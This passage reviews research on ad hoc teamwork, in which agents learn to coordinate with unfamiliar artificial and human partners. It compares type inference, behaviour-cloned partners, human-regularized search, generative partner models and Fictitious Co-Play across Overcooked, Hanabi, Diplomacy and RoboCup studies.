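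Rahman and colleagues trained the learner in teams of at most three and tested it in teams of up to five, with teammates who followed fixed policies and joined or left during play. In one game, agents of different strengths gather objects together. In Wolfpack, hunters must corner prey in groups, and in FortAttack, guards defend a fort. The average scores in the larger teams were:

| Learner | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
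|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based policy learning | 2.40 | 37.6 | 16.8 |
| Graph network, predictions as extra input | 1.80 | 30.9 | 8.1 |
| Graph network, no predictions | 2.07 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Plain network, predictions as extra input | 1.22 | 14.2 | −3.5 |
| Plain network, no predictions | 1.41 | 20.6 | −3.5 |
| Agent trained jointly with its own team (MADDPG) | 0.91 | 19.2 | −4.8 |

Giving the network predictions of its teammates' actions as an extra input does not reliably help. In Wolfpack, it helped the graph network a lot but made the plain network worse. Using the predictions as weights in the formula gave the best result in all three games. The jointly trained agent did badly, as self-play agents often do with teammates they have not trained with. The test teammates came from the same set of types as the training teammates, so the experiment tested new team sizes and combinations but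 not new types of teammate. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) extends the approach to games in which the learner sees only part of the state.

### The RoboCup drop-in games

From 2013 to 2015, RoboCup tested ad hoc teamwork on real robots. Teams of five small humanoid robots, all the same model, played soccer, and in the 2014 and 2015 drop-in games every robot on the pitch ran a different organisation's software. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) reports 38 games and 56 entries from 30 organisations.

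These conditions made it hard to identify a teammate's type. Games lasted 13 minutes on average, and a robot in the 2015 competition played seven or eight of them, with more than 20 different teammates in total. Entrants could not play 100,000 practice games with the other teams' robots beforehand. But the robots could send one another standard messages giving their position, their view of the ball and the role they intended to play. If those messages had been accurate, a robot would have had much less to infer about its teammates.

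Some robots misjudged where they were or reported balls that weren't there, and in 2014 some sent no messages. Of the 17 entrants who described their 2014 strategy, eight said they did not accept everything their teammates sent. In 2015 the organisers made the messages compulsory and barred robots that didn't send them, but seven of the 19 entrants who discussed the matter still ignored everything they received. Only three described checking whether a teammate's information was plausible. That check is the closest thing to type inference among the strategies that Genter and colleagues summarise, but it is more basic than PLASTIC's inference because it tests whether a teammate's reports are worth using at all.

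Most robots in 2014 went for the ball if it was near or nobody else was going for it, and otherwise took up a supporting position. A few that didn't rely on messages stood at a fixed spot and waited for the ball. In 2015, five entrants just chased the ball and kicked it towards the goal, whatever their teammates were doing. Entrants who wrote special behaviour for the drop-in games generally did better.

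Match results alone don't show how much better one robot is than another, because a good robot can land in a bad team. The organisers therefore combined match results with human judges' marks for teamwork. In 2014, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.36. Genter and colleagues think this suggests the judges saw something that goals don't measure, but they also report that judges were often confused about the criteria, so some of the disagreement is probably noise.

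### Learned types and partners who change

PLASTIC's weights are based on the assumption that a teammate keeps to one type. But people change their approach during a game, and a learner already confident about its partner's type may be slow to detect the change. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, an agent designed to handle such changes in a version of Overcooked with two recipes, orders that expire and food that burns.

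TALENTS learns its library from recorded games between artificial agents. An encoder network compresses a stretch of a player's behaviour into a few numbers, and a decoder network predicts the player's next actions from those numbers and the current view of the kitchen. Training the two together gives players with similar strategies similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups these numbers, and each group serves as a type. The decoder also supplies the practice partners, since it can turn numbers from one cluster into the actions of a cook with that strategy. The learner trains with these cooks, is told which cluster each belongs to, and learns which of its own actions to favour or avoid with each cluster.

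With a new partner, the cluster is unknown, and TALENTS estimates it by a method called *fixed-share*. After each action, it first reduces the weight of every cluster that predicted the action badly, much as Bayes' rule does. It then takes a fraction α of all the weight and divides it equally among the K clusters:

w_new(k) = (1 − α) · w_updated(k) + α / K

No weight can fall below α/K, so the learner never rules out a cluster. Suppose the partner in the onion kitchen behaves like type A for 30 rounds, fetching 24 times, and then turns into type B. Under Bayes' rule alone, the odds after those 30 rounds are about nine million to one in favor of A, and B becomes the more likely type only after 13 rounds in a row without a fetch. If the learner also shares 5% of the weight equally between the types after every round, three such rounds are enough. The drawback is that the learner can never be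 more than 97.5% sure of a partner's type, even if the partner never changes.

Li and colleagues tested TALENTS by switching the partner halfway through a game. A static version without the sharing step stayed with the first partner's strategy and scored noticeably lower in the second half.

TALENTS averaged 431 points over four layouts when paired with 12 unfamiliar artificial partners that did not switch. GAMMA, an earlier agent that also trains with generated partners, averaged 323, and an agent trained simply as a best response to the partner pool averaged 195. The order was reversed in Forced Coordination, where the simple best response scored 70, GAMMA 41 and TALENTS 28. Li and colleagues suspect that this layout rewards sticking to a precise role, and that preparing for many kinds of partner, including unhelpful ones, makes this harder.

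In an online study with 119 people on three of the layouts, TALENTS scored higher than both rivals. People rated it as more fluent and trustworthy than the simple best response, but not significantly more so than GAMMA. These comparisons don't show how much of the advantage comes from identifying the partner during play, because the agents also differed in the partners they trained with. Only the switching experiment isolates part of that inference.

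Fixed-share doesn't solve the problem of the closed library either. Li and colleagues argue that with a truly new partner, performance falls only to that of the best response to the closest strategy seen in training. But the theory behind fixed-share limits errors in predicting the partner's actions and doesn't directly limit the loss in score. A cluster may predict nearly everything a cook does except which way the cook goes around the stove, and that error can be enough to block the kitchen.

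*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) presents Partner-Aware Skill Discovery, a more recent method that doesn't name partner types. A high-level policy chooses among several learned skills, and a low-level policy carries out the chosen skill until it is time to pick another. Earlier methods of this kind rewarded skills merely for being distinguishable, which an agent can achieve with small quirks in its own movements that have nothing to do with the partner. The new method trains the agent with several frozen partners in parallel and adds a reward when game states reached with the same skill resemble one another across partners and differ from those reached with other skills. In Overcooked, the agent outscored earlier population-based and hierarchical agents, both with varied artificial partners and with models of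 human play. The extra reward doesn't itself ensure that partners who get the same skill are alike, so the high-level policy still has to learn which partners each skill suits.

### Guarantees and their conditions

None of these agents comes with a guarantee about its behavior. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) provides a limited one. The user of a Seldonian algorithm specifies a requirement and a tolerated probability of error. The algorithm returns a solution only if the data support the requirement at that level, and otherwise returns "no solution".

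The algorithm starts with a set of finished candidate policies, a list of possible teammate types, and records of earlier games in which the learner's policy is known. It uses these records to estimate how well each candidate would meet the requirement, such as how often it would agree with its teammates, giving more weight to games in which the learner acted as the candidate would. For each candidate, it then computes a lower bound that the true average exceeds with the chosen probability. It returns the candidate with the highest estimated reward among those whose bound clears the user's threshold.

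Using types is safer here than in PLASTIC. The algorithm picks the type that best fits the records and uses it to make the estimates less noisy, but the estimates remain correct on average even if the type is wrong. A missing type therefore means the algorithm needs more data, but it does not by itself produce false confidence.

Zorzi and colleagues tested the algorithm in three games. In the smallest, with ten states and three agents, it never returned a policy that broke the requirement, while a method that simply chose the policy with the highest estimated reward did so 10% to 25% of the time. In a cooperative form of blackjack, it needed at least 5,000 recorded games to return policies regularly. In a foraging game with more than 31,000 combinations of state and action, it found a policy about 75% of the time with 10,000 games. These results use the looser of two statistical bounds. That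 bound relies on an approximation, and in blackjack it occasionally allowed a policy that broke the requirement when data were very scarce. The stricter bound allowed none but needed more data.

The guarantee covers an average over games, so a policy that passes can still do badly in some of them. It also requires teammates to behave in deployment as they did in the records, so it doesn't cover a stranger who behaves differently. Finally, teammates must choose their actions in each state regardless of the learner's policy, which rules out a person who notices what the learner is doing and adjusts.

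## Does training with a model of human play help with real people?

A library of types helps an agent cooperate with people only if some of the types behave like people. The most direct way to get such a type is to record people playing and train a model to imitate them. Carroll and colleagues tested this idea in Overcooked in 2019, and later work still uses their method as a baseline.

### Two copies of the same players

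The researchers recruited pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and recorded their games. They discarded unfinished games and games that scored about what one person could have managed alone. That left 12 to 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 timesteps long. They randomly split the games into two groups and trained a model on each by behaviour cloning. One model, the clone, was the learner's frozen partner in training. The other, the human proxy, stood in for a person when they tested the learner. If they had used one model for both, they would have tested the learner with the same partner it had practised with.

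Half a dozen or so games is very little data, so the researchers gave each model 64 hand-chosen features, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the cook, instead of the whole kitchen. The models sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers also added a fixed rule that made them act at random after three timesteps in the same place. Paired with copies of themselves, most of the models scored about as well as an average person on three layouts. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

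On every layout except Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone, the learner began in self-play, because a learner that started with a competent clone tended to settle into letting the clone do the work. The researchers then gradually reduced the self-play to zero, and the learner finished training with the clone alone. In Coordination Ring, this changeover ran from timestep 2 million to timestep 6 million.

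Self-play agents scored far less with the human proxy than with their own copies, and struggled to match the clone's score with the proxy. The learner trained with the clone did better. To find out how much better it could have done, Carroll and colleagues trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy itself. Its score is a fairer comparison than a self-play score, because a slow partner limits what any agent can achieve. The learner fell short of the gold standard because it had practised with a slightly wrong model of the proxy, even though the clone and the proxy copied the same group of players.

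An inaccurate model of the partner hurt a planning agent much more. On the two layouts where planning was feasible, the researchers built a planner that computes a nearly optimal course of action for a known partner. It did well when given the proxy's true policy. When it was given the clone's policy and paired with the proxy, the two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. The planner would expect a move that the proxy didn't make, then make the same plan again. The experiment somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the researchers had removed all randomness from both models to keep the planning manageable, so nothing could break the deadlock.

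### The study with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people and gave each of them one agent to play with on all five layouts, trained through self-play, through population-based training or with the clone. Teams with the clone-trained agent scored highest on three layouts and roughly tied with the better of the other two groups on the rest. Average scores differed between agent types by more than chance would explain (analysis of variance, main effect of agent type, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In direct comparisons, teams with the clone-trained agent outscored those with the self-play agent (p = .01) and those with the population-trained agent (p < .01).

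The clone-trained agents sometimes seemed to accommodate their human partners. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and would wait there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents acted as if everyone would travel in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent also stuck to the shortest route when taking a plate to a finished soup, but it tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions. Carroll and colleagues present these observations as speculation and did not count how often each behaviour occurred.

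The statistical result is fairly fragile. The researchers excluded 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the lead over population-based training remained significant, but the lead over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06). A reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' paper noted that the error bars were clearly separated on only two layouts. Everyone also played the layouts in the same order, so practice may explain some of the differences between layouts, but not between agents.

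The gain was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people, unlike the proxy, can learn an agent's habits and work around them, which helps self-play agents most. The clone was also a better model of the proxy than of any new person, since it had the same design as the proxy and learned from the same players. The comparison is also inexact because the researchers found better training settings after the study and updated the simulation results, but did not repeat the study with people.

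On the two layouts with poor clones, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the learner had trained with a partner much weaker than most people, so its strategy still did not fit how a human teammate would act. Better models of people should help most on layouts like these, and several later methods try to provide them.

### Starting the clone from a competent player

An untrained neural network acts more or less at random, so behaviour cloning has to teach it both the game and how people play it from the same few recordings. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, propose starting with a network that has already learned the game in self-play, then training it on the human data. The "prior" is the assumption that people play closer to optimally than to randomly, so the data only need to teach the network how human play differs from optimal play.

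The researchers tested this on a set of about ten trillion possible small kitchens. Nobody could hand-pick suitable features for so many layouts, so the clones had to learn from a full description of the kitchen. The data came from 40 games played by a simulated human, which the researchers had fitted partly to real play. They used half of the games for training.

An ordinary clone never delivered a soup in any of the five test kitchens. The clones that started from self-play did deliver soups, and their scores were much closer to the simulated human's. Yet the ordinary clone was about as good on the usual measure of prediction error. People wait on about 55% of timesteps because the game runs faster than they act, and the ordinary clone kept its error low mainly by assigning too much probability to waiting.

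Learners trained with ordinary clones did worse with the simulated human than plain self-play agents did, so a bad enough model of people can be worse than none. Learners trained with the improved clones did best on almost every test layout, though sometimes by a small margin. No real people took part. Yang and colleagues say that slowness is the main human weakness in these simple kitchens, which suits a method that assumes people otherwise play well. The improved clones might help less in a game where people use mistaken strategies.

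### Staying close to human play

Clones are often weaker than the people they copy, especially in games that require planning. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the example of Maia, a chess program trained to imitate people. The version that copies players rated 1900 to 1999 plays clearly below that level in all but the fastest games. Searching ahead for better moves makes a clone stronger, but it can also lead to moves that no person would expect. Jacob and colleagues therefore have the search maximise

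reward − λ · D(π ‖ τ), where D(π ‖ τ) = Σ_a π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a))

Here τ is the frozen human policy and π is the agent's own. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies match and large when the agent often does things that people rarely do. The number λ sets the price of being unlike people. If the agent estimates that action a is worth Q(a), the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

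Suppose people go clockwise around the stove 90% of the time, and λ is 1. If going the other way earns one extra point, the agent still goes clockwise 77% of the time. If it earns five extra points, the agent goes clockwise only 6% of the time. The agent therefore follows human habits less often as the gain from departing from them grows. With λ at 0.1, even a one-point gain would make it go the other way almost every time.

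Searching this way made the clones play better and more like humans. The strongest Maia model's accuracy at predicting human moves rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. In both chess and Go, clones using some search settings won more than 90% of games against clones without search and still predicted human moves more accurately.

This method uses the frozen model of people to anchor the agent's own behaviour, whereas Carroll and colleagues used theirs as a partner. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, combined the two roles in two-player Hanabi. A clone trained on about 240,000 human games averaged 19.7 points when paired with a copy of itself. An agent trained as an ordinary best response to the clone averaged 23.2 when paired with it. Hu and colleagues found that score suspiciously high for such a weak partner, and thought the agent might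 have adapted to the clone's flaws.

Their own method has three steps. First, they improve the model of human play: they run it with search at several values of λ, which produces players of different strengths, and train a new network to copy the results. Next, they freeze that network and train the learner to play with it, giving the learner a small penalty for moves that people rarely make. Finally, the learner searches ahead during real games, mainly to avoid disastrous moves in positions it has never seen.

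Fifty-six people, from newcomers to experts, played one game with each of three partners. They averaged 14.5 points with a human expert, 16.7 with the ordinary best response and 17.2 with the new agent. The standard errors were between 1.3 and 1.5 points, so these results don't show which agent is better, and even the agents' lead over the human experts is uncertain. In a second test, experts played about 110 games with each agent. They averaged 22.2 points with the new agent and 21.2 with the ordinary best response, and 32% of their games with the new agent were perfect, against 23% with the ordinary best response. Neither difference reached the usual level of significance (p = .097 for the scores and p = .058 for perfect games). A point is hard to gain so near the maximum of 25, but the improvement is modest for a method whose first step alone used 500 graphics processors for 42 hours.

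*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same objective to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need one another's support. In the no-press version, players cannot talk. During training, each simulated player maximises reward minus λ times its divergence from the frozen human policy, and λ can differ between players.

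Different settings of λ correspond to different training methods. If λ is very large for everyone, all the players are clones. If it is zero for the learner and very large for the rest, the learner trains as a best response to frozen clones. If it is zero for everyone, the result is self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues' agent, Diplodocus, models the others as a mixture of players with high and low λ, and uses a low λ itself.

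Four agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one agent and six people in each game. An equal share of the points would be about 14%. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, the best response to the clone 23%, and the self-play agent 13%, with standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points. Knowledge of human play made a large difference, but the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus is better than the simpler best response. Diplodocus had a much larger lead over the best response in games among artificial agents, at 28% to 29% against 18%. A high score in Diplomacy is also weaker evidence of good teamwork than one in Overcooked, because a player can earn it at other players' expense.

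### Sampling partners from a generative model

A single clone mixes the habits of everyone it copies. If half the players pass onions over the counter and half carry them around it, the clone may switch between the two habits in a way no actual player does. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, address this by learning a range of partners. Their method, GAMMA, uses an encoder and a decoder much like those in the later TALENTS. For each training game, GAMMA draws a new list of style numbers, z, the decoder turns it into a partner, and the learner plays with that partner.

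The recordings can come from people or from artificial agents. Artificial agents can supply 100,000 games, whereas Liang and colleagues had at most a few dozen human games per layout. They therefore learned the range of playing styles from the artificial games and used the human games to choose which part of that range to train on. They encoded the human games, averaged the encodings, and drew training partners from a normal distribution centred on that average. They also adjusted the decoder using the human games.

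They tested nine agents with 80 people, in Counter Circuit and in a harder version where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table leaves out two weaker artificial pools and the agents based on them.

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Two-soup version |
|---|---|---|
| Best artificial pool | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Partners generated from that pool | 81.1 | 88.3 |
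| Behaviour-cloned partner | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Partners generated from human games only | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Partners generated from the pool, steered by human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The old method of training with a clone did surprisingly well. It was far behind the best artificial pool in Counter Circuit but far ahead of it in the harder kitchen. In both kitchens it also beat Fictitious Co-Play, which trains with a frozen pool of self-play agents, even though earlier work had found Fictitious Co-Play to be better.

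Steered GAMMA had the highest average score in both kitchens, but its lead over the clone-trained agent in the harder kitchen was not significant (p = .426). Liang and colleagues report gains of 60% and 43% over the best earlier methods in their text, but the scores in their table show gains of only about 20% and 9%.

The human games themselves seem to have added about 10 points in Counter Circuit and 5 in the harder kitchen. Those are the margins by which steered GAMMA outscored the agent trained with partners generated from the same pool. The 5-point gain is only slightly larger than its standard error. TALENTS later outscored GAMMA with people, but Li and colleagues had trained that version of GAMMA on artificial partners, so their study did not test the human steering.

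### Human data against methods that use none

The broadest comparison comes from Hanabi. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, obtained about 148,000 games from an online community whose members share a set of conventions. They used all of these games to build human proxies and released only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games for others to train with. To make the proxies, they first cloned the players and then improved the clones through self-play with a penalty for drifting away from human play. The average scores with the proxies were:

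| Training method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.0 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Self-play kept close to a clone | Released games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| The clone itself | Released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |
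| Best response to a clone | All games | 22.6 | 18.8 |

With two players, training with a clone that averages 2.1 points produced a learner that averages 19.4. A clone can make many sensible, human-like moves and still score zero in most games, because a team that loses all three lives scores zero here. Such a clone can still teach a learner what people mean by their hints.

This result is also some evidence against the suspicion that clones help in Overcooked merely because the learner sees more of the kitchen. The Fictitious Co-Play agent practised with 144 different frozen partners and should have seen many unfamiliar positions, but it scored five points less than the best response to one bad clone. In a game that depends on conventions, human data seem to help in a way that varied partners alone do not. With three players, however, the two agents scored almost the same, and Dizdarević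 and colleagues trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent for each setting.

Off-Belief Learning did even better with two players, and it used no human games. It restricts how agents may interpret one another's past moves, which keeps them from inventing private codes. A best response to a clone of the full dataset scored higher, but the comparison favors it because the proxies were built from the same games. Dizdarević and colleagues didn't test any of these agents in games with real people, though they call such games the ultimate check on their proxies.

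Two studies from 2026 tested agents with real people after training them without human data. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with varied, deliberately imperfect artificial partners and reported that they also coordinated well with 40 people in Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with a frozen pool across many kitchens, and it outscored all five rival methods when playing with people. None of the five used human games, and the study included neither a clone-trained agent nor GAMMA. The study therefore does not show whether a method that used human data would have done better, or whether such data would have improved their agent.

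Human knowledge can also come from written instructions. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues gave language models a description of the conventions that online Hanabi players use, and had them write a program that follows those conventions. They then trained an agent in self-play while pulling it towards the program's choices, much as Jacob and colleagues pull a search towards a clone of human play. This method scored highest of those they compared, both with Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies and with a separate program that Hanabi players had built to follow their conventions. The approach depends on people having written down their conventions. Hanabi players do this in detail, but people sharing a kitchen mostly don't.

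## Can a pool of frozen artificial partners replace human data?

A designer with no recordings of people and no written account of their conventions can still train artificial practice partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) did this in Overcooked, and the resulting agent scored higher with people than one trained with a behaviour-cloned partner. Several of the studies above used their method, Fictitious Co-Play, as a baseline.

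### Two stages of training

In the first stage, 32 agents train by self-play, each playing only with copies of itself. They differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights. Each run lasts a billion timesteps, and the program saves a copy of the agent, called a checkpoint, every ten million. The researchers keep three checkpoints per agent: the first, which acts more or less at random; the last; and the one whose score is closest to half the last one's. They freeze these 96 checkpoints to use as partners.

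In the second stage, a new learner plays each game with a partner drawn at random from the 96, and training pushes it towards a best response to the whole pool. The learner's network has memory, so it can react to what its partner did earlier in the game.

The seeds are meant to supply different conventions, such as going clockwise or counterclockwise around the stove. The checkpoints add different levels of skill and require no extra training, since every agent plays badly before it becomes competent.

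Strouse and colleagues freeze the partners so that the learner has to adapt to them and cannot rely on them to adapt to it. They contrast this with population play, in which 32 agents learn together. When these agents share the reward, they have an incentive to become alike, and much of the variety disappears. This argument is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of freezing. Population play also lacks the old checkpoints, and the researchers did not test the same 96 partners while letting them learn.

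### Why clumsy partners help

To see which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained some learners without the early checkpoints. They also varied the partners' networks, giving some no memory or far fewer units. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in 540 timesteps across the five layouts.

| Test partner | All checkpoints | Finished partners only | All checkpoints, varied networks | Finished partners only, varied networks |
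|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the early checkpoints cut the score with the human proxy by more than half. A learner trained without them could barely make soup with an untrained partner, presumably because every partner it had practised with did a full share of the work. Varying the networks recovered some of the loss but didn't help when the early checkpoints were included.

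Removing checkpoints also shrinks the pool from 96 partners to 32, so the drop in performance might have come from having fewer partners. Another experiment makes this unlikely. A learner trained with only 12 partners of mixed skill (three checkpoints from each of four seeds) delivered 8.4 soups with the human proxy, much better than the learner trained with 32 experts.

The last row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because the full pool contained untrained agents of the same kind. The first row matters more because neither learner had practised with a model of human play.

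Zhang and colleagues, whose learner also practised with early, middle and late checkpoints, found signs that it adapted to each partner rather than coping with weak ones by doing everything itself. They trained a simple classifier to predict the partner's stage of training from the learner's internal memory. The predictions were better than chance and improved as the game went on. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the learner usually put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, apparently leaving the partner to finish the other one. With a less trained partner, it tended to turn to the other pot and add the last onion itself, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

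The classifier also worked to some extent on people. Those it placed in the "late" group reported the most experience with Overcooked, on average. But a half-trained network is an odd substitute for a human beginner because it makes random moves at full speed, while beginners hesitate, read the screen and follow mistaken plans.

### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online. Each person played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents and earned ten cents for every soup. After every second game, they reported which of their last two partners they preferred. The agents had trained by self-play, by population play, by Fictitious Co-Play with or without the early checkpoints, or by learning a best response to one clone.

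Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups overall than teams with any other agent (p < .001 in every comparison), and they did as well or better on each layout. People also preferred this agent to each of the others, though only narrowly over the clone-trained agent (p = .047). On the Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination layouts, they sometimes preferred another agent.

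People clearly preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-play agent (p = .003), even though they delivered about as many soups with each. Human data may therefore make an agent more pleasant to work with even when it doesn't improve the score.

The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved on 35% of timesteps, more than any other agent on every layout except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it spent less time stuck behind people. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others waited for the person to give way.

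They also measured how evenly each player used the pots in two-pot kitchens. A gap of 0 means equal use, and a gap of 1 means the player used only one pot. People had an average gap of 0.14 and the Fictitious Co-Play agent 0.11, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. This is good evidence that the Fictitious Co-Play agent's habits fitted people's habits, but weaker evidence that it adapted to its partner, because an agent that alternated between the pots regardless of its partner would also have a gap near zero.

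### Ten rounds of the lever game

A repeated version of the lever game illustrates what an agent can and cannot learn from a frozen pool. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) has language-model agents play such a game with equal payoffs for every lever. The version here uses the payoffs from Hu and colleagues, in which nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. The pool has nine frozen partners, one for each lever that gives 1, and each partner always pulls its own lever. A game lasts ten rounds with the same partner, and both players see which levers were pulled.

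The learner can't know its partner's lever in the first round, so it guesses and is right one time in nine. It then knows the answer and copies its partner for the remaining nine rounds. Its expected score is

1/9 + 9 × 1 = 9.11

A learner with no memory would have to guess every time and would expect a total of only 1.11. The best response to this pool is therefore to follow, and nobody had to program that rule or show the learner a human example. Strangers who can't learn from each other should both pull the odd lever, which scores 9 over ten rounds. Following does slightly better, but only in games of at least nine rounds.

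Less skilled partners make the learner's task harder. Suppose a half-trained partner pulls its favourite lever 60% of the time and each of the other eight better levers 5% of the time. A learner that copies the partner's last pull will match the next one 38% of the time. If it instead pulls the lever the partner has chosen most often, its success rate rises towards 60%. When the pool includes such partners, the learner therefore does better by using a partner's whole record instead of its latest move.

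But the learner still never discovers what the odd lever is useful for, because no partner pulls it. Even if some partners did, the learner would pull it first only if they made up more than about 11% of the pool. Training also doesn't determine how the learner responds if a stranger pulls the odd lever. It will follow and score 8.1 if it has learned "do what the partner did" as a general rule, but it may not follow if it has memorised nine separate responses.

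In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained an Overcooked learner by Fictitious Co-Play. Although the partners in its pool came from different seeds, most of them specialised in fetching onions, so the learner rarely needed to. When the researchers paired it with four new hand-written partners, it put no onions in the pot, and with the least compatible of the four it scored zero in every training run.

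Liang and colleagues saw a comparable failure with real people in their kitchen with onion and tomato soups. One of their artificial pools, made with the CoMeDi method, contained no partner that used tomatoes. The learner trained with it averaged 27 points with people, while the clone-trained agent averaged 85. Generating extra partners from the same pool raised the score only to 35, because the generator had no tomato strategies to learn from either.

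### One clone against 96 partners

The study with 114 people shows that an agent can cooperate well with people in Overcooked without any human data. It doesn't show that human data are worthless, because the rival agent was trained with so little of it. Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games per layout, each 1,200 timesteps long. They used half of the data for the clone that served as the training partner and half for the human proxy, so the clone learned each layout from the equivalent of two and a half games. The clones played poorly on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, as clones did in the 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues.

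The comparison also varied both the number of partners and their source. One agent practised with 96 artificial partners and the other with a single model of people, so the difference in results could come from the number alone. A fairer comparison would have had the second agent practise with many models of people.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, trained 20 clones on the same human games with different random seeds, and drew the learner's partner from all 20. This learner needed no extra human data and did better than one trained with the best single clone, both in average score with new simulated partners and in tests of unusual situations. Separately trained networks make different errors in situations the data don't cover, so a learner that relies on one clone's errors will fail with the next. The gain is still a little surprising,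 because clones trained on the same games should be fairly similar.

More variety did not always help. Knott and colleagues also wrote a planning program with adjustable settings for human-like traits, such as how far ahead it plans and how often it pauses. Training with 20 versions of it generally did no better than training with one, and sometimes did worse. Results improved slowly with larger groups, of up to 500, but still fell well short of those from training with clones. The researchers suspect that the versions differed so much that learning became too hard. None of these tests involved real people, and half of the simulated partners used to measure average score were clones, which may have favoured clone-trained learners. Strouse and colleagues cite the result and suggest combining the variety of their pool with the human-like play of clones.

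In Liang and colleagues' study, the clone-trained agent did better, averaging 54 points in Counter Circuit and 85 in the two-soup kitchen, while Fictitious Co-Play averaged 26 and 34. Their clone had more data to learn from, with 15 long recordings for Counter Circuit and 38 shorter ones for the other kitchen, although they set some aside for testing.

The test also used a scaled-down version of Fictitious Co-Play. The pool came from eight seeds instead of 32, and the learner trained for 100 million timesteps, a tenth as long as the original learner, which had to learn five layouts. Learners that used human data trained for 150 million. The smaller pool alone probably can't explain such a large gap. In Strouse and colleagues' experiments, cutting the pool from 32 seeds to eight lowered deliveries with the human proxy by about 14%, from 10.6 to 9.1, whereas the clone-trained agent in Counter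 Circuit scored twice as much as the Fictitious Co-Play agent. It is unclear how much the shorter training contributed.

The Hanabi results from Dizdarević and colleagues also count against artificial pools. With two players, Fictitious Co-Play did worse than the clone-trained agent, even though its pool was larger than in the original version of the method. With three players, the average scores were nearly equal, but the median was 12 points for the clone-trained agent and 6 for the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which evidently did well in some games and very badly in many others.

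An artificial pool may be able to replace human data only to the extent that self-play produces the habits people have, which would explain the disagreement. In a small kitchen there are few sensible ways to make soup, and self-play finds many of them. Adding a second recipe adds strategies that a pool can miss. Hanabi players use hints in ways that depend on a shared history, and there is little reason to expect self-play from a random seed to reproduce that history.

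General knowledge about people might replace recordings of them. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) builds artificial partners with limits on perception and movement taken from research on human physiology. These partners behave somewhat like real players but vary less. Agents trained with them did as well in cross-play as the strongest competing agents. Their performance didn't drop when the researchers changed how the test partners were generated, while that of Fictitious Co-Play agents did. The researchers have yet to test whether this training helps human teammates, but they plan a study with people.

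### What a pool costs

Fictitious Co-Play replaces recorded human games with computation. The 32 partners and the learner each trained for a billion timesteps, and a run took between three and eight days. The human recordings in the same study were 25 games, or about 100 minutes of play at the speed used in the later games with people. Recruiting people has other drawbacks, including for their privacy, but in a game this simple, a modest amount of human data takes little time or money to collect. The case for artificial partners is stronger in tasks where people are slow, hard to recruit or expensive to record.

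Enlarging the pool soon stopped helping in Overcooked. Paired with the human proxy, learners delivered 8.4 soups when the pool came from four seeds, 10.2 with 16, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128. The last two differences are within the variation between training runs. But Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might require an unrealistically large pool.

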